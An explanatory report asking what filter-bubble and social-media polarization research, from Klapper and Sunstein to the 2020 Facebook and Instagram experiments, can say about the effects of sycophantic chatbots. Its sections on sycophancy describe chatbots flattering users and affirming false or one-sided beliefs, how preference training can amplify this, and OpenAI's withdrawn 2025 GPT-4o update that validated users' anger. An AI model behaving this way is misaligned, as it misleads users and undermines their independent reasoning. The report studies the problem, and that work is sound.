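# What filter-bubble and social-media polarization research can tell us about the effects of sycophantic AI

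## The prediction at issue and the terms needed to state it

A filter bubble is an information environment in which an algorithm shows a person mostly views they agree with. The activist Eli Pariser popularized the term in 2011, when people worried that search engines and social media would isolate citizens from one another and drive them apart politically. Researchers and commentators now make a similar prediction about AI chatbots, which often agree with their users more than they should, a tendency known as sycophancy. They predict that someone who talks politics with a sycophantic chatbot will become more extreme, more certain or more hostile to the other side.

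Two decades of research on filter bubbles and polarization ought to help in judging the effects of sycophantic AI. Researchers found that isolation among like-minded people was rarer than feared, and large experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 barely changed political attitudes. But the research did not define its terms consistently. *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) collects definitions of "filter bubble" that range from a personal universe of information to a group of people who prefer to talk among themselves. Studies that start from such different definitions cannot confirm or contradict one another, and research on chatbots risks the same problem.

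### From reinforcement to filter bubbles

The idea that media reinforce what people already think is much older than the internet. *What We Know About the Effects of Mass Communication* (Klapper, 1957) reviewed research on persuasion and concluded that mass media are more likely to reinforce opinions than to change them. In Erie County during the 1940 presidential campaign, about ten times as many voters kept their opinions as were converted. People sought out material they agreed with, remembered it selectively and belonged to groups that shared their views.

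Klapper used "reinforcement" to mean that people kept their existing opinions. The ten-to-one ratio does not imply that voters grew more extreme, and it could somewhat reassure a reader worried about propaganda. Later writers accepted that people had these selective habits but drew a much more pessimistic conclusion.

The image they used came from Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of MIT's Media Lab. In a passage of his 1995 book *Being Digital*, archived in Elon University's database of early internet predictions, he imagined a newspaper called "The Daily Me" that would carry only what its one reader wanted. He liked the idea, and he also imagined a "Daily Us" for leisurely Sundays. In his version, readers would control the selection themselves, with a knob for turning personalization up or down and a slider for moving the coverage of public affairs from left to right.

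In *Democracy and the Internet*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2001) warned against the Daily Me. He argued that a democracy needs encounters that people did not choose and experiences that they share, and that perfect filtering would remove both. He also offered a mechanism, group polarization, in which like-minded people tend to hold a more extreme version of their original view after discussing an issue. Psychologists explain this in two ways. Members of a group that leans one way hear many new arguments for their side and few against it. They also want the others' approval and shift toward the group's dominant position to get it. An agreeable chatbot can plainly supply one-sided arguments, but it is much less obvious whether anybody shifts position to impress a chatbot.

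Sunstein claimed less than people often attribute to him. In his exchange of letters with Fallows (2002), he called the Daily Me a thought experiment and said he had never suggested that most people were using the internet to narrow their horizons. Some readers thought even this modest version overstated the problem. Schudson, in *Shaking Hands*, replied that citizens also share the experiences of everyday life, which had not been shrinking, and judged the concern exaggerated though not misplaced.

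Pariser shifted the blame from readers to the software. *Cause for Concern*, an extract from his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, argues that the bubble is new because each person is alone in it, cannot see it, and never chose to enter it. A Fox News viewer knows roughly what slant to expect, but a Google user does not know what Google has assumed about them. Pariser's evidence was thin. On The Diane Rehm Show (2011), he described asking two friends to search for the oil company BP; one got news of its oil spill and the other got stock tips. In the same interview, he said it feels cozy to visit a site and conclude that "the whole world agrees with me". That description fits a flattering chatbot better than a page of search results.

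This report uses separate terms for Sunstein's worry and Pariser's. An echo chamber is an information environment in which a person meets mostly views they already hold, whatever the cause. A filter bubble is an echo chamber produced by algorithmic personalization rather than by the person's own choices.

### Sycophancy, and why training can produce it

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user more than the evidence warrants or an impartial adviser would. Early research on language models used a narrower definition. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) describes a popular one from Sharma and colleagues, which covers responses that match the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. This definition works when a user thinks Nice is the capital of France, but it works badly when a user has behaved selfishly toward a friend and wants to hear otherwise.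 Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore added "social sycophancy", in which the model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image.

Most political questions also fall outside the factual definition, since no fact settles what abortion law ought to be. A chatbot can mislead a user on these questions without saying anything false, by giving only the arguments for the user's side. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a test that can handle such cases, in which affirmation becomes sycophantic when it reduces epistemic integrity, independent reasoning or appropriate correction. Warmth, politeness and genuine agreement do not count. This broader definition requires somebody to judge what an impartial adviser would have said, and reasonable judges will differ on contested political questions.

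The usual explanation for sycophancy points to training on human approval, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a program that gives each response a score r so that the scores predict the raters' choices. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the probability that raters prefer response A to response B is

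P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The developers next train the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses without moving too far from its original behavior. In the idealized case, the new probability of each response is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β measures how strongly the training favors high scores.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that agreement with a user's false belief becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher for agreeing responses than for correcting ones. An invented example shows how a mild preference can have a large effect. A model starts out agreeing with an error 30% of the time, and raters prefer agreement to correction in 62% of comparisons, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.5. Agreement rises to about 41% with β = 1 and to about 76%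 with β = 4, though the raters' preference is the same in both cases. If a model almost never agreed with the error to begin with, there is little agreement to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues then looked for such gaps in public reward models. They added a user's mistaken hint to each factual question, generated 64 answers that agreed with the hint and 64 that corrected it, and compared the average scores. The agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and the correcting answers scored higher on most prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring answers made the model more sycophantic where agreement scored higher and less sycophantic elsewhere, so training on approval does not push every answer toward agreement.

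In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded responses in three datasets of human preferences and measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable of two responses than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third, and it was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. For mistaken moral claims, it ranged from +23.4 points among volunteers on an open website to −2.3 among annotators recruited across five countries, so the results seem to depend a good deal on who does the rating and under what instructions. These findings weaken the claim that raters generally want flattery. They don't refute the amplification mechanism, because the team did not train models on these datasets and the mechanism only requires raters to favor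 agreement on some prompts.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model days after release because it flattered users and validated their anger and doubts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably amplified this behavior.

Information about the user can also increase sycophancy, so approval is not its only source. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short user profile directly before the question and found that inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. Because the profiles were synthetic, the figure measures the models' sensitivity to them and is weak evidence of how often real users encounter the problem. Still, this effect is the closest chatbot equivalent of what Pariser had in mind, a system that changes its output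 according to who the user appears to be.

### Four outcomes that share one name

"Polarization" can refer to at least four things. Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the opposing one. Attitude extremity is how far a person's position on an issue lies from the midpoint of the scale. Certainty is how sure the person is of that position. Segregation of exposure is the extent to which the sources people see are like-minded (leaning the user's way) rather than cross-cutting (leaning the other way).

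Take an invented user, Ruth, who favors stricter gun laws and spends two months discussing them with an agreeable chatbot.

| Outcome | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude extremity | Distance of her position from the midpoint of a 0–100 scale | 20 | 20 |
| Certainty | How sure she is, from 0 to 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Affective polarization | Warmth toward her own party minus warmth toward the other | 40 | 40 |
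| Segregation of exposure | Like-minded share of her political news sources | 55% | 55% |

Ruth wants the same laws as before and dislikes the other party no more than before, but she has become much harder to talk out of her position. A researcher who asked only about her position would report that the chatbot had no effect. A slightly different chatbot, which gave her new arguments for strict laws while describing gun owners sympathetically, might raise her extremity and lower her affective polarization. If the researcher counted the chatbot as a news source, her exposure would look more segregated even though she reads the same newspapers.

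Some researchers measure these outcomes separately. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) summarizes experiments in which Steve Rathje and colleagues asked participants both how strongly they supported gun control and how certain they were.

Exposure concerns what reaches people, while the other three outcomes concern what people think and feel. Stray and colleagues emphasize this distinction. A study can show that a system delivers one-sided material without showing whether the material changed anyone's mind.

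### How to read an experiment

People who seek out an agreeable chatbot may have been more certain to begin with, so comparing them with everyone else shows little about the chatbot's effect. Random assignment solves this problem by letting chance decide who gets which chatbot. The groups then start out alike on average, and a later difference between them, beyond what chance would produce, is an effect of the chatbot. Random assignment of individuals usually misses spillover, an effect on people other than the one whose feed or chatbot the researchers changed, such as the relatives Ruth argues with at dinner.

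Studies use different scales, so researchers often express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much answers vary within a group. If answers on a 100-point scale have an SD of 25 points, a shift of 2 points is 0.08 SD. That would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 53rd percentile.

A null result is an estimate that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. How informative it is depends on the study's precision. Suppose two experiments both estimate an effect of 0.02 SD. With 500 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.14 SD; with 10,000 in each group, it runs from about −0.01 to 0.05. Both results are null. The ends of each interval can serve as equivalence bounds, meaning that the study can confidently rule out effects outside them. If 0.1 SD is the smallest effect worth worrying about, only the larger study rules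 out an effect that large. Rathje and colleagues, for instance, found that a chatbot without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, and how informative that finding is depends on how large an increase their data could exclude.

Choosing the smallest effect that matters is a judgment that can't be settled by statistics alone. Averages can also mislead, because, as Stray and colleagues point out, a tiny average effect is compatible with large effects on a few people, or with effects that build up over longer than the study lasted.

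The estimated effect also depends on the comparison group. Suppose average certainty is 64 after a chat with an agreeable chatbot, 58 after a chat with one that argues back, and 63 in a no-chat control, a group that answers the same questions without talking to a chatbot. The agreeable chatbot raised certainty by 6 points compared with the chatbot that argued back, but by only 1 point compared with the control. The other 5 points are there because the chatbot that argued back lowered certainty.

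Tappin raises this problem in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026), about the experiments of Cheng and colleagues on personal conflicts. One experiment compared a sycophantic chatbot with an alternative instructed to regard the user's behavior as unjustified. This design isolates the effect of more versus less sycophancy, and Tappin doesn't object to it for that purpose. But to learn how the arrival of agreeable chatbots affects people, researchers should compare using them with whatever people would have done otherwise. For many, that means confiding in a spouse or friend, who may also be fairly sycophantic.

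### Two shortcuts

It is tempting to skip all this and reason straight from social media to chatbots. People do so in opposite directions.

One shortcut is to treat the chatbot as a stronger filter bubble. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) asks whether personalized AI is an echo chamber "on steroids". In MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, the researcher Shomik Jain warns that people who outsource their thinking to a model for a long time may end up in an echo chamber they cannot escape. An opinion piece in the Miami Herald argues that chatbots warrant more skepticism than social media did, partly because the same advertising model will reward whatever holds attention.

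This reasoning assumes that a chatbot does what a personalized feed does, only more intensely, and that greater intensity produces a greater effect. It also assumes that chatbots side with their users on politics, that people discuss politics with them often enough to matter, and that the other things people read and hear do not cancel the effect.

The other shortcut is to conclude that the fear of sycophantic chatbots is overstated because the fear of filter bubbles was. This assumes that the null results from social media reflect negligible effects rather than effects the studies could not detect. It also assumes that whatever kept the effects of feeds small will also keep the effects of chatbots small in one-on-one conversations. Finally, it assumes that chatbots would change the same outcomes researchers measured on social media, so that a user like Ruth, whose opinions stay steady while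 her certainty rises, would have shown up in the data.

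## Measuring exposure on social media: how common echo chambers are

A feed is unlikely to polarize people with one-sided political news if it rarely shows them any. Around 2010, researchers began using browsing records, and later Facebook's own logs, to measure how much like-minded and cross-cutting material people came across. Most found less isolation than feared, but how much less depends on what they counted, and some studies that seem to disagree about the internet were using different units.

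### An index of segregation

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*, used the isolation index, a measure borrowed from research on racial segregation. A news site's conservative share is the percentage of conservatives among its visitors, leaving out people who call themselves middle-of-the-road. A person's conservative exposure is the average of that share across the sites they visit. The isolation index is the average conservative exposure of conservatives minus that of liberals. It equals 0 when the two groups use the same sites in the same proportions, and 100 when they have no site in common.

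Suppose conservatives and liberals each make 100 visits to three invented sites.

| Site | Visits by conservatives | Visits by liberals | Conservative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | 24 | 6 | 80% |
| Mainstream | 70 | 70 | 50% |
| Left-leaning | 6 | 24 | 20% |

The conservatives' average exposure is 0.24 × 80 + 0.70 × 50 + 0.06 × 20 = 55.4%. The same sum for liberals gives 44.6%, so the index is 10.8 points. If the mainstream site closed and nobody replaced those visits, the figures would be 68% and 32%, and the index would rise to 36. The partisan sites are equally lopsided in both cases, but the index is low in the first because most visits go to the mainstream site.

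Real online news reading in 2009 looked much like the first case. Using data on 119 sites from comScore, which tracks the browsing of a large panel, Gentzkow and Shapiro found that the average conservative's exposure was 60.6% and the average liberal's was 53.1%, an index of 7.5. That is roughly the difference between getting all one's news from USA Today's website and getting it all from CNN's. Four big sites with fairly mixed audiences accounted for more than half of all visits. A person who read only foxnews.com would have had a more conservative news diet than 99% of online news readers.

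The index was 1.8 for broadcast television news, 3.3 for cable and 10.4 for national newspapers, so online news was more segregated than television news but less segregated than national newspapers. Face-to-face contact was more segregated than any of these media, at 16.8 for co-workers, 24.3 for family and 30.3 for the people respondents trusted. By this measure, workplaces were more than twice as segregated as online news, although Sunstein had contrasted the internet with the chance encounters of streets and workplaces. The comparison is rough because the figures for personal contacts rely on people's reports of one another's politics.

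The result also depends on what counts as a visit. When Gentzkow and Shapiro gave every person equal weight, the index was 3.2 if they counted each site once a month, 5.3 if once a day and 10.8 if once a minute. None of these values suggests that people were cut off from opposing views, but the highest is more than three times the lowest for the same people and sites.

### A single visit and a steady diet

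Visitors to the websites of the conservative broadcasters Rush Limbaugh and Glenn Beck were more likely than the typical online news reader to have visited nytimes.com in the same month. Gentzkow and Shapiro took this as evidence against echo chambers. People with strong views tend to read a lot of news from many outlets, including some they presumably dislike.

In *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*, Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016) counted the articles people read and reached a more pessimistic conclusion about similar readers. They examined three months of browsing in 2013 by 50,000 Americans who regularly read news online. They ranked 100 outlets by the politics of their audiences and treated the most liberal and most conservative thirds as partisan. Among readers with a clear political lean, less than 5% of the partisan articles they read came from outlets on the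 other side. For readers well to the right of Fox News, the figure was 3%.

These findings are compatible. Someone who opens hundreds of political pages a month will probably land on the New York Times at least once, so a count of who visited at all makes that person's reading look varied. The share of articles from each source shows how they spend their time. The share seems more useful for predicting how a source affects people, since one visit a month is unlikely to offset a daily habit.

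Flaxman and colleagues also compared the ways people reached their news. They measured segregation as the typical gap between two randomly chosen readers in the conservative share of the outlets they read. For opinion pieces, the gap was 13 points when readers went straight to an outlet, 17 when they came through social media and 20 when they came through a search engine. The wider gaps seem to support Pariser, but readers who came through social media or search also saw more from the opposing side. Among readers who went straight to an outlet, 78% got most of their news from a single publication. Social media can be associated with both a wider gap and more variety because a feed mixes in links from many outlets, most of which lean the reader's way and a few of which do not.

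Estimates also depend on the year. *(Almost) Everything in Moderation* (Guess, 2021) used browsing data to compare the overall slant of Democrats' and Republicans' media diets. The two distributions overlapped by nearly 65% in 2015 and by roughly 50% in 2016, an election year. Most people had fairly moderate diets in both years. Other research on the 2016 campaign was more worrying. *Partisan Enclaves and Information Bazaars*, on the Journal of Politics blog, describes 99 days of browsing by about a thousand adults, whose news reading was far more partisan than earlier studies implied. *Partisan Selective Exposure in Online News Consumption* (Peterson, Goel and Iyengar, 2021) found isolation in election news two to three times as high as previous estimates. Some of this increase probably reflects the campaign and some the focus on political news, which leaves out much of the neutral reading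 that kept the index low in 2009. Peterson and colleagues also found that people who used outlets that matched their politics did not change their evaluations of the candidates.

### Friends, ranking and clicks

Browsing records show what people read, but not how much of it was due to an algorithm and how much to their own choices. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015) could partly separate the two in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, because they worked at Facebook and had its logs. They studied 10.1 million US users who stated their politics on their profiles, and 226,000 links to stories about politics, world affairs and similar subjects. They scored each story by the average politics of the people who shared it, then measured which stories users' friends posted, which appeared on users' screens, and which users clicked. The team's summary, *Exposure to Diverse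 Information on Facebook* (2015), gives the share of stories at each stage that were cross-cutting, meaning aligned with the opposing political side.

| Stage | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| If stories came from random users | 45% | 40% |
| Stories that friends shared | 23% | 34% |
| Stories that appeared in the feed | 22% | 33% |
| Stories that the user clicked | 20% | 29% |

People's friends had the largest effect on the share of political content they saw from the other side, especially for liberals. Facebook's ranking reduced that share by about one percentage point. Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choices limited exposure to the other side more than algorithms did.

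That conclusion is a little too strong. People click more on stories higher in the feed, so the team adjusted for position before estimating the effect of clicking. After the adjustment, conservatives were 17% less likely to click a cross-cutting story than a like-minded one, and liberals were 6% less likely. Ranking had made cross-cutting stories 5% less likely to appear for conservatives and 8% less likely for liberals, so for liberals it had a slightly larger effect than clicking. The two effects are also hard to separate completely, because the ranking depended partly on which websites' links a user had clicked before.

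Friendships may not be purely the user's choice either, because Facebook suggests whom to befriend. Messing later acknowledged in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023) that the 2015 article had ignored the possible influence of those suggestions. Also, only about 9% of US users stated their politics, and they may well differ from everyone else. Even with these caveats, a loss of one percentage point is hard to reconcile with Pariser's picture of software quietly removing the other side. The large drop happened earlier, when people acquired their friends.

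### Audits of YouTube

YouTube relies much more on recommending videos from strangers, so friends cannot determine most of what users see there. Outside researchers usually lack access to YouTube's logs, so they run audits in which they program automated accounts to watch chosen videos and record what YouTube recommends next. Because the researchers control how each account behaves, they can attribute differences in the accounts' recommendations to the algorithm.

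An audit's design determines which questions it can answer. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) audited YouTube during the 2022 French presidential campaign. Each automated browser opened a random video in the national news section, let autoplay run through four more, and saved about 20 recommendations at several steps. Because the browsers had no viewing history, the audit could show what YouTube promotes to newcomers but not whether it tailors political content to individuals. In *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026) designed an audit closer to Pariser's concern. Their accounts interact with articles on news sites, where Google's trackers can observe them, before the researchers collect YouTube's recommendations.

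Stray and colleagues emphasize that automated accounts keep to their habits more rigidly than people do, so studies that use them to watch partisan videos can greatly overstate how often the system recommends extreme ones. Studies with real users are therefore valuable. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) summarizes one by Brown and colleagues, in which 527 people moved through YouTube following randomly assigned rules. They found minimal evidence of filter bubbles. The same survey describes an audit by Ribeiro and colleagues of 330,000 videos from 349 political channels, which found that recommendations led from milder content toward the far right. Both findings can be correct, because a route to extreme videos can exist even if few people follow it.

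Brown and colleagues did find that YouTube amplified moderately conservative videos, and a tilt like this can look like a filter bubble. If a platform pushes everyone to the right, conservatives see more like-minded material and liberals see more cross-cutting material, whereas personalization would show both groups more like-minded material. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), an audit, reports that Republican accounts received about 11.8% more recommendations from their own side than Democratic accounts did from theirs, and about 7.5% fewer from the opposing side. An auditor who had tested only Republican accounts might have reported a bubble. Similarly, a chatbot that leans left with everybody could be mistaken for a sycophantic one if it were tested only with liberal users, even though it does not flatter conservative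 users.

### Websites or individual articles

In 2023, Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues published an analysis in *Science* of political news on Facebook during the 2020 election, covering 208 million US users. They measured segregation in two ways, treating everything from a website as a single source or treating each link separately. The second method gave a much higher figure.

For example, a newspaper could have two columnists and an audience that is half conservative and half liberal, with conservatives making 90% of the visits to one columnist's articles and liberals making 90% of the visits to the other's. If a researcher counts by website, everyone visits the same place and the isolation index is 0. If the researcher counts by article, conservatives make up an average of 82% of the audience for the articles conservatives read and 18% for the articles liberals read, so the index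 is 64. The problem is worse for a site like YouTube, which hosts videos from every part of the political spectrum.

Most earlier research, including that of Gentzkow and Shapiro and of Flaxman and colleagues, measured segregation by outlet and so probably understated it. Gentzkow and Shapiro anticipated this objection. They looked at days when one story dominated the news, such as the 2008 election and the 2007 Virginia Tech shooting, and reasoned that conservatives and liberals would then be reading about the same thing. Segregation was slightly lower than usual on those days, which is somewhat reassuring, although people can read very different articles about the same event.

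González-Bailón and colleagues also compared the links that users could have seen, given their friends, groups and the Pages they followed, with the links they were shown. They concluded that segregation was higher in the second set, which would make Facebook's ranking partly responsible. In the letter *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), Messing objected that the rise appeared only when the team counted by website. When they counted by link, segregation was about the same before and after ranking. He added that the team had warned in its own article against relying on counts by website.

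González-Bailón and Lazer replied that the overall figure hid differences among sources. Ranking made links from friends and Pages more segregated but links from Facebook groups much less segregated. It also increased segregation among the users most interested in politics. Ranking increased polarization too, a separate measure of how far news audiences divided into two distant camps. This was true whether the team counted by website or by link, and the isolated cluster on the right grew.

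Messing's claim about the overall effect is better supported, because the link-level data do not show that ranking made political news more segregated on the whole. But an average near zero can result from real effects in opposite directions, and a user who gets news from friends and belongs to no groups would experience only the increase. Neither side disputes that segregation in political news was high in 2020 or that a large conservative echo chamber existed, but they disagree about how much of the segregation ranking caused. The analysis left out the systems that suggest friends, Pages and groups, so it could not show how much Facebook's algorithms contributed in total.

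Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of echo chamber research*, compared 129 studies and found that the conclusions varied with the method. Studies of homophily, the tendency of similar people to connect, and studies using computational methods often supported the echo chamber hypothesis, while studies of the content people were exposed to more often challenged it. This makes sense because a map of who follows whom leaves out what people see elsewhere, while a measure of their whole media diet includes a lot of television and mainstream news. Hartmann and colleagues also attribute part of the disagreement to differences among countries and platforms, so a finding about American Facebook users may not hold for YouTube viewers in France.

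### What Facebook users saw in 2020

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) gives the most complete figures for a single platform. Before running an experiment, the team measured what adult US users saw between late June and late September 2020. About 231 million people in the US used Facebook each month at the time. A Facebook program estimated each user's politics on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right). The team scored Pages and groups by their audiences, and counted a friend, Page or group as liberal at 0.4 or below and conservative at 0.6 or above. Sources in between counted as neither like-minded nor cross-cutting.

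The median user got 50.4% of what they saw from like-minded sources and 14.7% from cross-cutting ones. The variation among users was large.

| Share of views from like-minded sources | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Over 75% | 20.6% |
| 50–75% | 30.6% |
| 25–50% | 25.6% |
| Under 25% | 23.1% |

So about half of users got most of their feed from people and organizations on their own side. These figures describe the sources of posts, not the opinions in them, so they don't by themselves show an echo chamber. A dog photo posted by a conservative user's conservative cousin counts as like-minded content. For the median user, Facebook classified only 6.9% of the content they saw as "civic", meaning political, and 6.7% as news. The median user got 55% of their civic content from like-minded sources.

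These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much like-minded politics a person saw each day. The average member of the experiment's control group, whose feed the researchers left alone, had 267 views of content on a typical day:

267 × 0.069 × 0.55 ≈ 10.

That works out to about ten posts a day, out of 267. The estimate is good only to an order of magnitude, because it multiplies an average for people who joined the experiment by two medians for all users. Multiplying medians does not generally give the median of the product, and the participants used Facebook more than the general user did. A typical user probably saw fewer than ten.

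Ten posts a day still adds up to about 900 over three months. Nyhan and colleagues also note that posts without explicit politics can carry political cues, and like-minded sources supplied 143 of the 267 daily views. But anyone predicting that Facebook polarizes its typical user has to explain how roughly this much material could do so while competing with television, conversation and everything else that person hears. Predictions about sycophantic chatbots need a similar estimate of how much relevant material the typical user sees.

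A minority of users may be more of a concern than the typical user, however. The 20.6% who got more than three-quarters of their feed from like-minded sources are about 48 million people. For civic content alone, 29% of users were above that threshold. Many of them saw little political content, but some must have seen a lot. If a user had the same 267 daily views, but a third were political and 90% of those came from like-minded sources, they would see about 80 like-minded political posts a day, eight times the rough estimate for a typical user.

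Other studies also find a small group of this kind. Guess found that a few partisans accounted for a disproportionate share of the traffic to slanted websites. Flaxman and colleagues found that only 4% of their initial 1.2 million people had read at least ten substantive news articles and two opinion pieces in three months. If one-sided media affected only such people, a study of all users could easily miss the effect. An effect of 0.3 SD on 5% of users would raise the average by 0.015 SD, which would be hard to distinguish from zero even in an experiment with 10,000 people in each group. Nyhan and colleagues recommend that future studies recruit more of the people like-minded content might affect most.

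## The 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments: what was changed and what was measured

To test whether feeds change people's minds, academics and employees of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, randomly altered what some users of the two platforms saw around the 2020 US presidential election. In separate experiments, they showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources, sorted posts by date, removed reshared posts, removed political ads, and paid people to leave the platforms. People's feeds often changed a lot, but their political attitudes barely did.

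### How Meta and the academics divided the work

Facebook (2020) announced the project that August. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside academics and chose 15 others to join them. The company paid for the research, but the academics took no money for their work. NORC, a survey institute at the University of Chicago, helped collect the data.

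The lead academics had the final say on the analysis and text of each paper. Meta could review papers before publication and remove confidential or personal information, but it could not block a result. The team also preregistered each experiment, recording their hypotheses, outcomes and methods before they had the data. When a survey covers dozens of attitudes, researchers who choose their outcomes afterwards can report only the few that moved, or the few that did not. Preregistration makes either kind of selection visible.

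Meta still had a good deal of influence, though it seems to have had more over which questions the team asked than over the results. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, spent more than 500 hours observing the project at its invitation. He told Hendrix, in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (2023), that the academics never had individual users' raw data, although they could check the code that Meta's researchers ran on it. Meta also declined to test kinds of feed that would have required new engineering. It encouraged the team to finish the feed experiments first, and its researchers had expected those to show the smallest effects. Wagner judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission". In a disclosure attached to *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow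 and colleagues, 2024), nine of the academics, including Stroud and Tucker, report past or present ties to Meta such as grants, fees or shares.

Participants were volunteers, recruited through invitations that Facebook and Instagram placed at the top of users' feeds in August and September 2020. For the Facebook half of the experiment that paid people to leave, Meta invited 10.6 million users. Of these, 673,388 clicked the invitation, 52,821 agreed to take part, and 19,857 met the requirements and completed the first full survey, or about one in every 530 people invited. These participants were more liberal and more interested in politics than Facebook users in general. The researchers gave extra weight to the answers of underrepresented groups, which corrects for differences in traits such as party and education but not for whatever else makes someone join a study.

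### Fewer posts from like-minded sources

Nyhan and colleagues measured how much like-minded content ordinary users saw and also ran the most direct test of whether it polarizes them. They randomly assigned 23,377 Facebook users to keep their usual feed or to see less content from friends, Pages and groups that shared their politics. The change lasted from September 24 to December 23, 2020.

Facebook made the change by moving posts from like-minded sources down the feed, where people were less likely to reach them. It demoted all of these sources' posts because nonpolitical posts can also signal which side someone is on, and because some users saw so little politics that removing only political posts would hardly have altered their feeds. In a pretest, the team had looked for the strongest demotion that would not leave some people's feeds nearly empty.

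Like-minded sources made up 36.2% of what the treated group saw and 53.7% of what the control group saw, a cut of about a third. On a typical day, a treated user saw 92 posts from like-minded sources and a control user saw 143. The share from cross-cutting sources, those on the other political side, rose by about 7 percentage points, and the share from sources in the political middle rose by about 10. Treated users also saw slightly less uncivil content and less content from sources that had repeatedly posted misinformation.

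Treated users reacted less to like-minded posts in total because they saw fewer of them, but they were more likely to react to each one they saw. Their rate of commenting and resharing was 0.13 SD higher than the control group's, and their rate of clicking and liking was 0.04 SD higher. Nyhan and colleagues conclude that changing the algorithm cannot fully counteract people's tendency to seek out agreeable material. It may also be that the like-minded posts users still saw after the demotion were the ones Facebook had originally ranked highest, which were probably the ones users most wanted to comment on.

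The team surveyed participants twice after the election, while the altered feeds were still running, and combined the answers into eight preregistered measures:

- affective polarization
- ideological extremity
- how consistently people's issue positions matched their ideology
- how consistently their views of social and political groups did
- how consistently their votes and opinions of the candidates did
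- beliefs about election misconduct and results that favored their own party
- views of the electoral system that favored their own party
- respect for election norms

None of these is a measure of certainty, so the experiment could not have detected a change like Ruth's.

None of the eight measures changed significantly. Seven of the estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. The eighth, for votes and opinions of the candidates, was 0.056 SD in the opposite direction from what the echo chamber theory predicts, since people who saw less like-minded content became slightly more consistent with their ideology. Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out effects beyond ±0.12 SD on every measure. An effect of that size would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile.

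For affective polarization, they report a minimum detectable effect of 0.019 SD in the sample. This is the smallest true effect that an experiment would probably pick up, and 0.019 is remarkably small. A simple comparison of two groups of about 11,700 people has a standard error (the typical size of chance differences) of

√(1/11,700 + 1/11,700) ≈ 0.013 SD.

Experiments are conventionally designed to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, which requires the effect to be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 0.037 SD here. The team could detect smaller effects because they had surveyed the same people before the experiment. Someone who despised the other party in September will very likely despise it in November, so most of the variation among people is predictable and can be subtracted. The earlier answers would have to account for nearly three-quarters of that variation to lower the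 detectable effect from 0.037 to 0.019 SD. The limit of ±0.12 SD is wider because it has to cover all eight measures, including the least precise, and because weighting the sample to represent Facebook users makes the estimates noisier.

Nyhan and colleagues checked whether the average hid larger effects on some users. They estimated effects separately by users' ideology, political sophistication, digital literacy, and how much political and like-minded content they had previously seen. None of the 272 preregistered subgroup estimates was significant after they adjusted for the number of tests. Without that adjustment, about 14 of the 272 tests would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the change affected nobody. These results are evidence against a large hidden effect, although subgroup estimates are less precise than those for the whole sample.

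### Chronological feeds and feeds without reshares

Critics of social media often blame the ranking algorithm, which favors posts that users seem likely to react to. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced this algorithm on both Facebook and Instagram for three months with a feed that put the newest posts first.

People with chronological feeds spent much less time on the two platforms. According to Prithvi Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), they spent some of that time on TikTok and YouTube instead. On Facebook, content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. People also saw more political content and more content from moderate friends. None of this significantly changed affective polarization, political knowledge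 or issue polarization, which is how closely a person's opinions match their party's.

These changes might well have had opposing effects on polarization. Extra political content from untrustworthy sources could increase it, while less incivility and less time on the platform could reduce it. The experiment measured only the net effect, which is the right measure for a regulator considering whether to require chronological feeds, but is less useful for learning what any single kind of content does.

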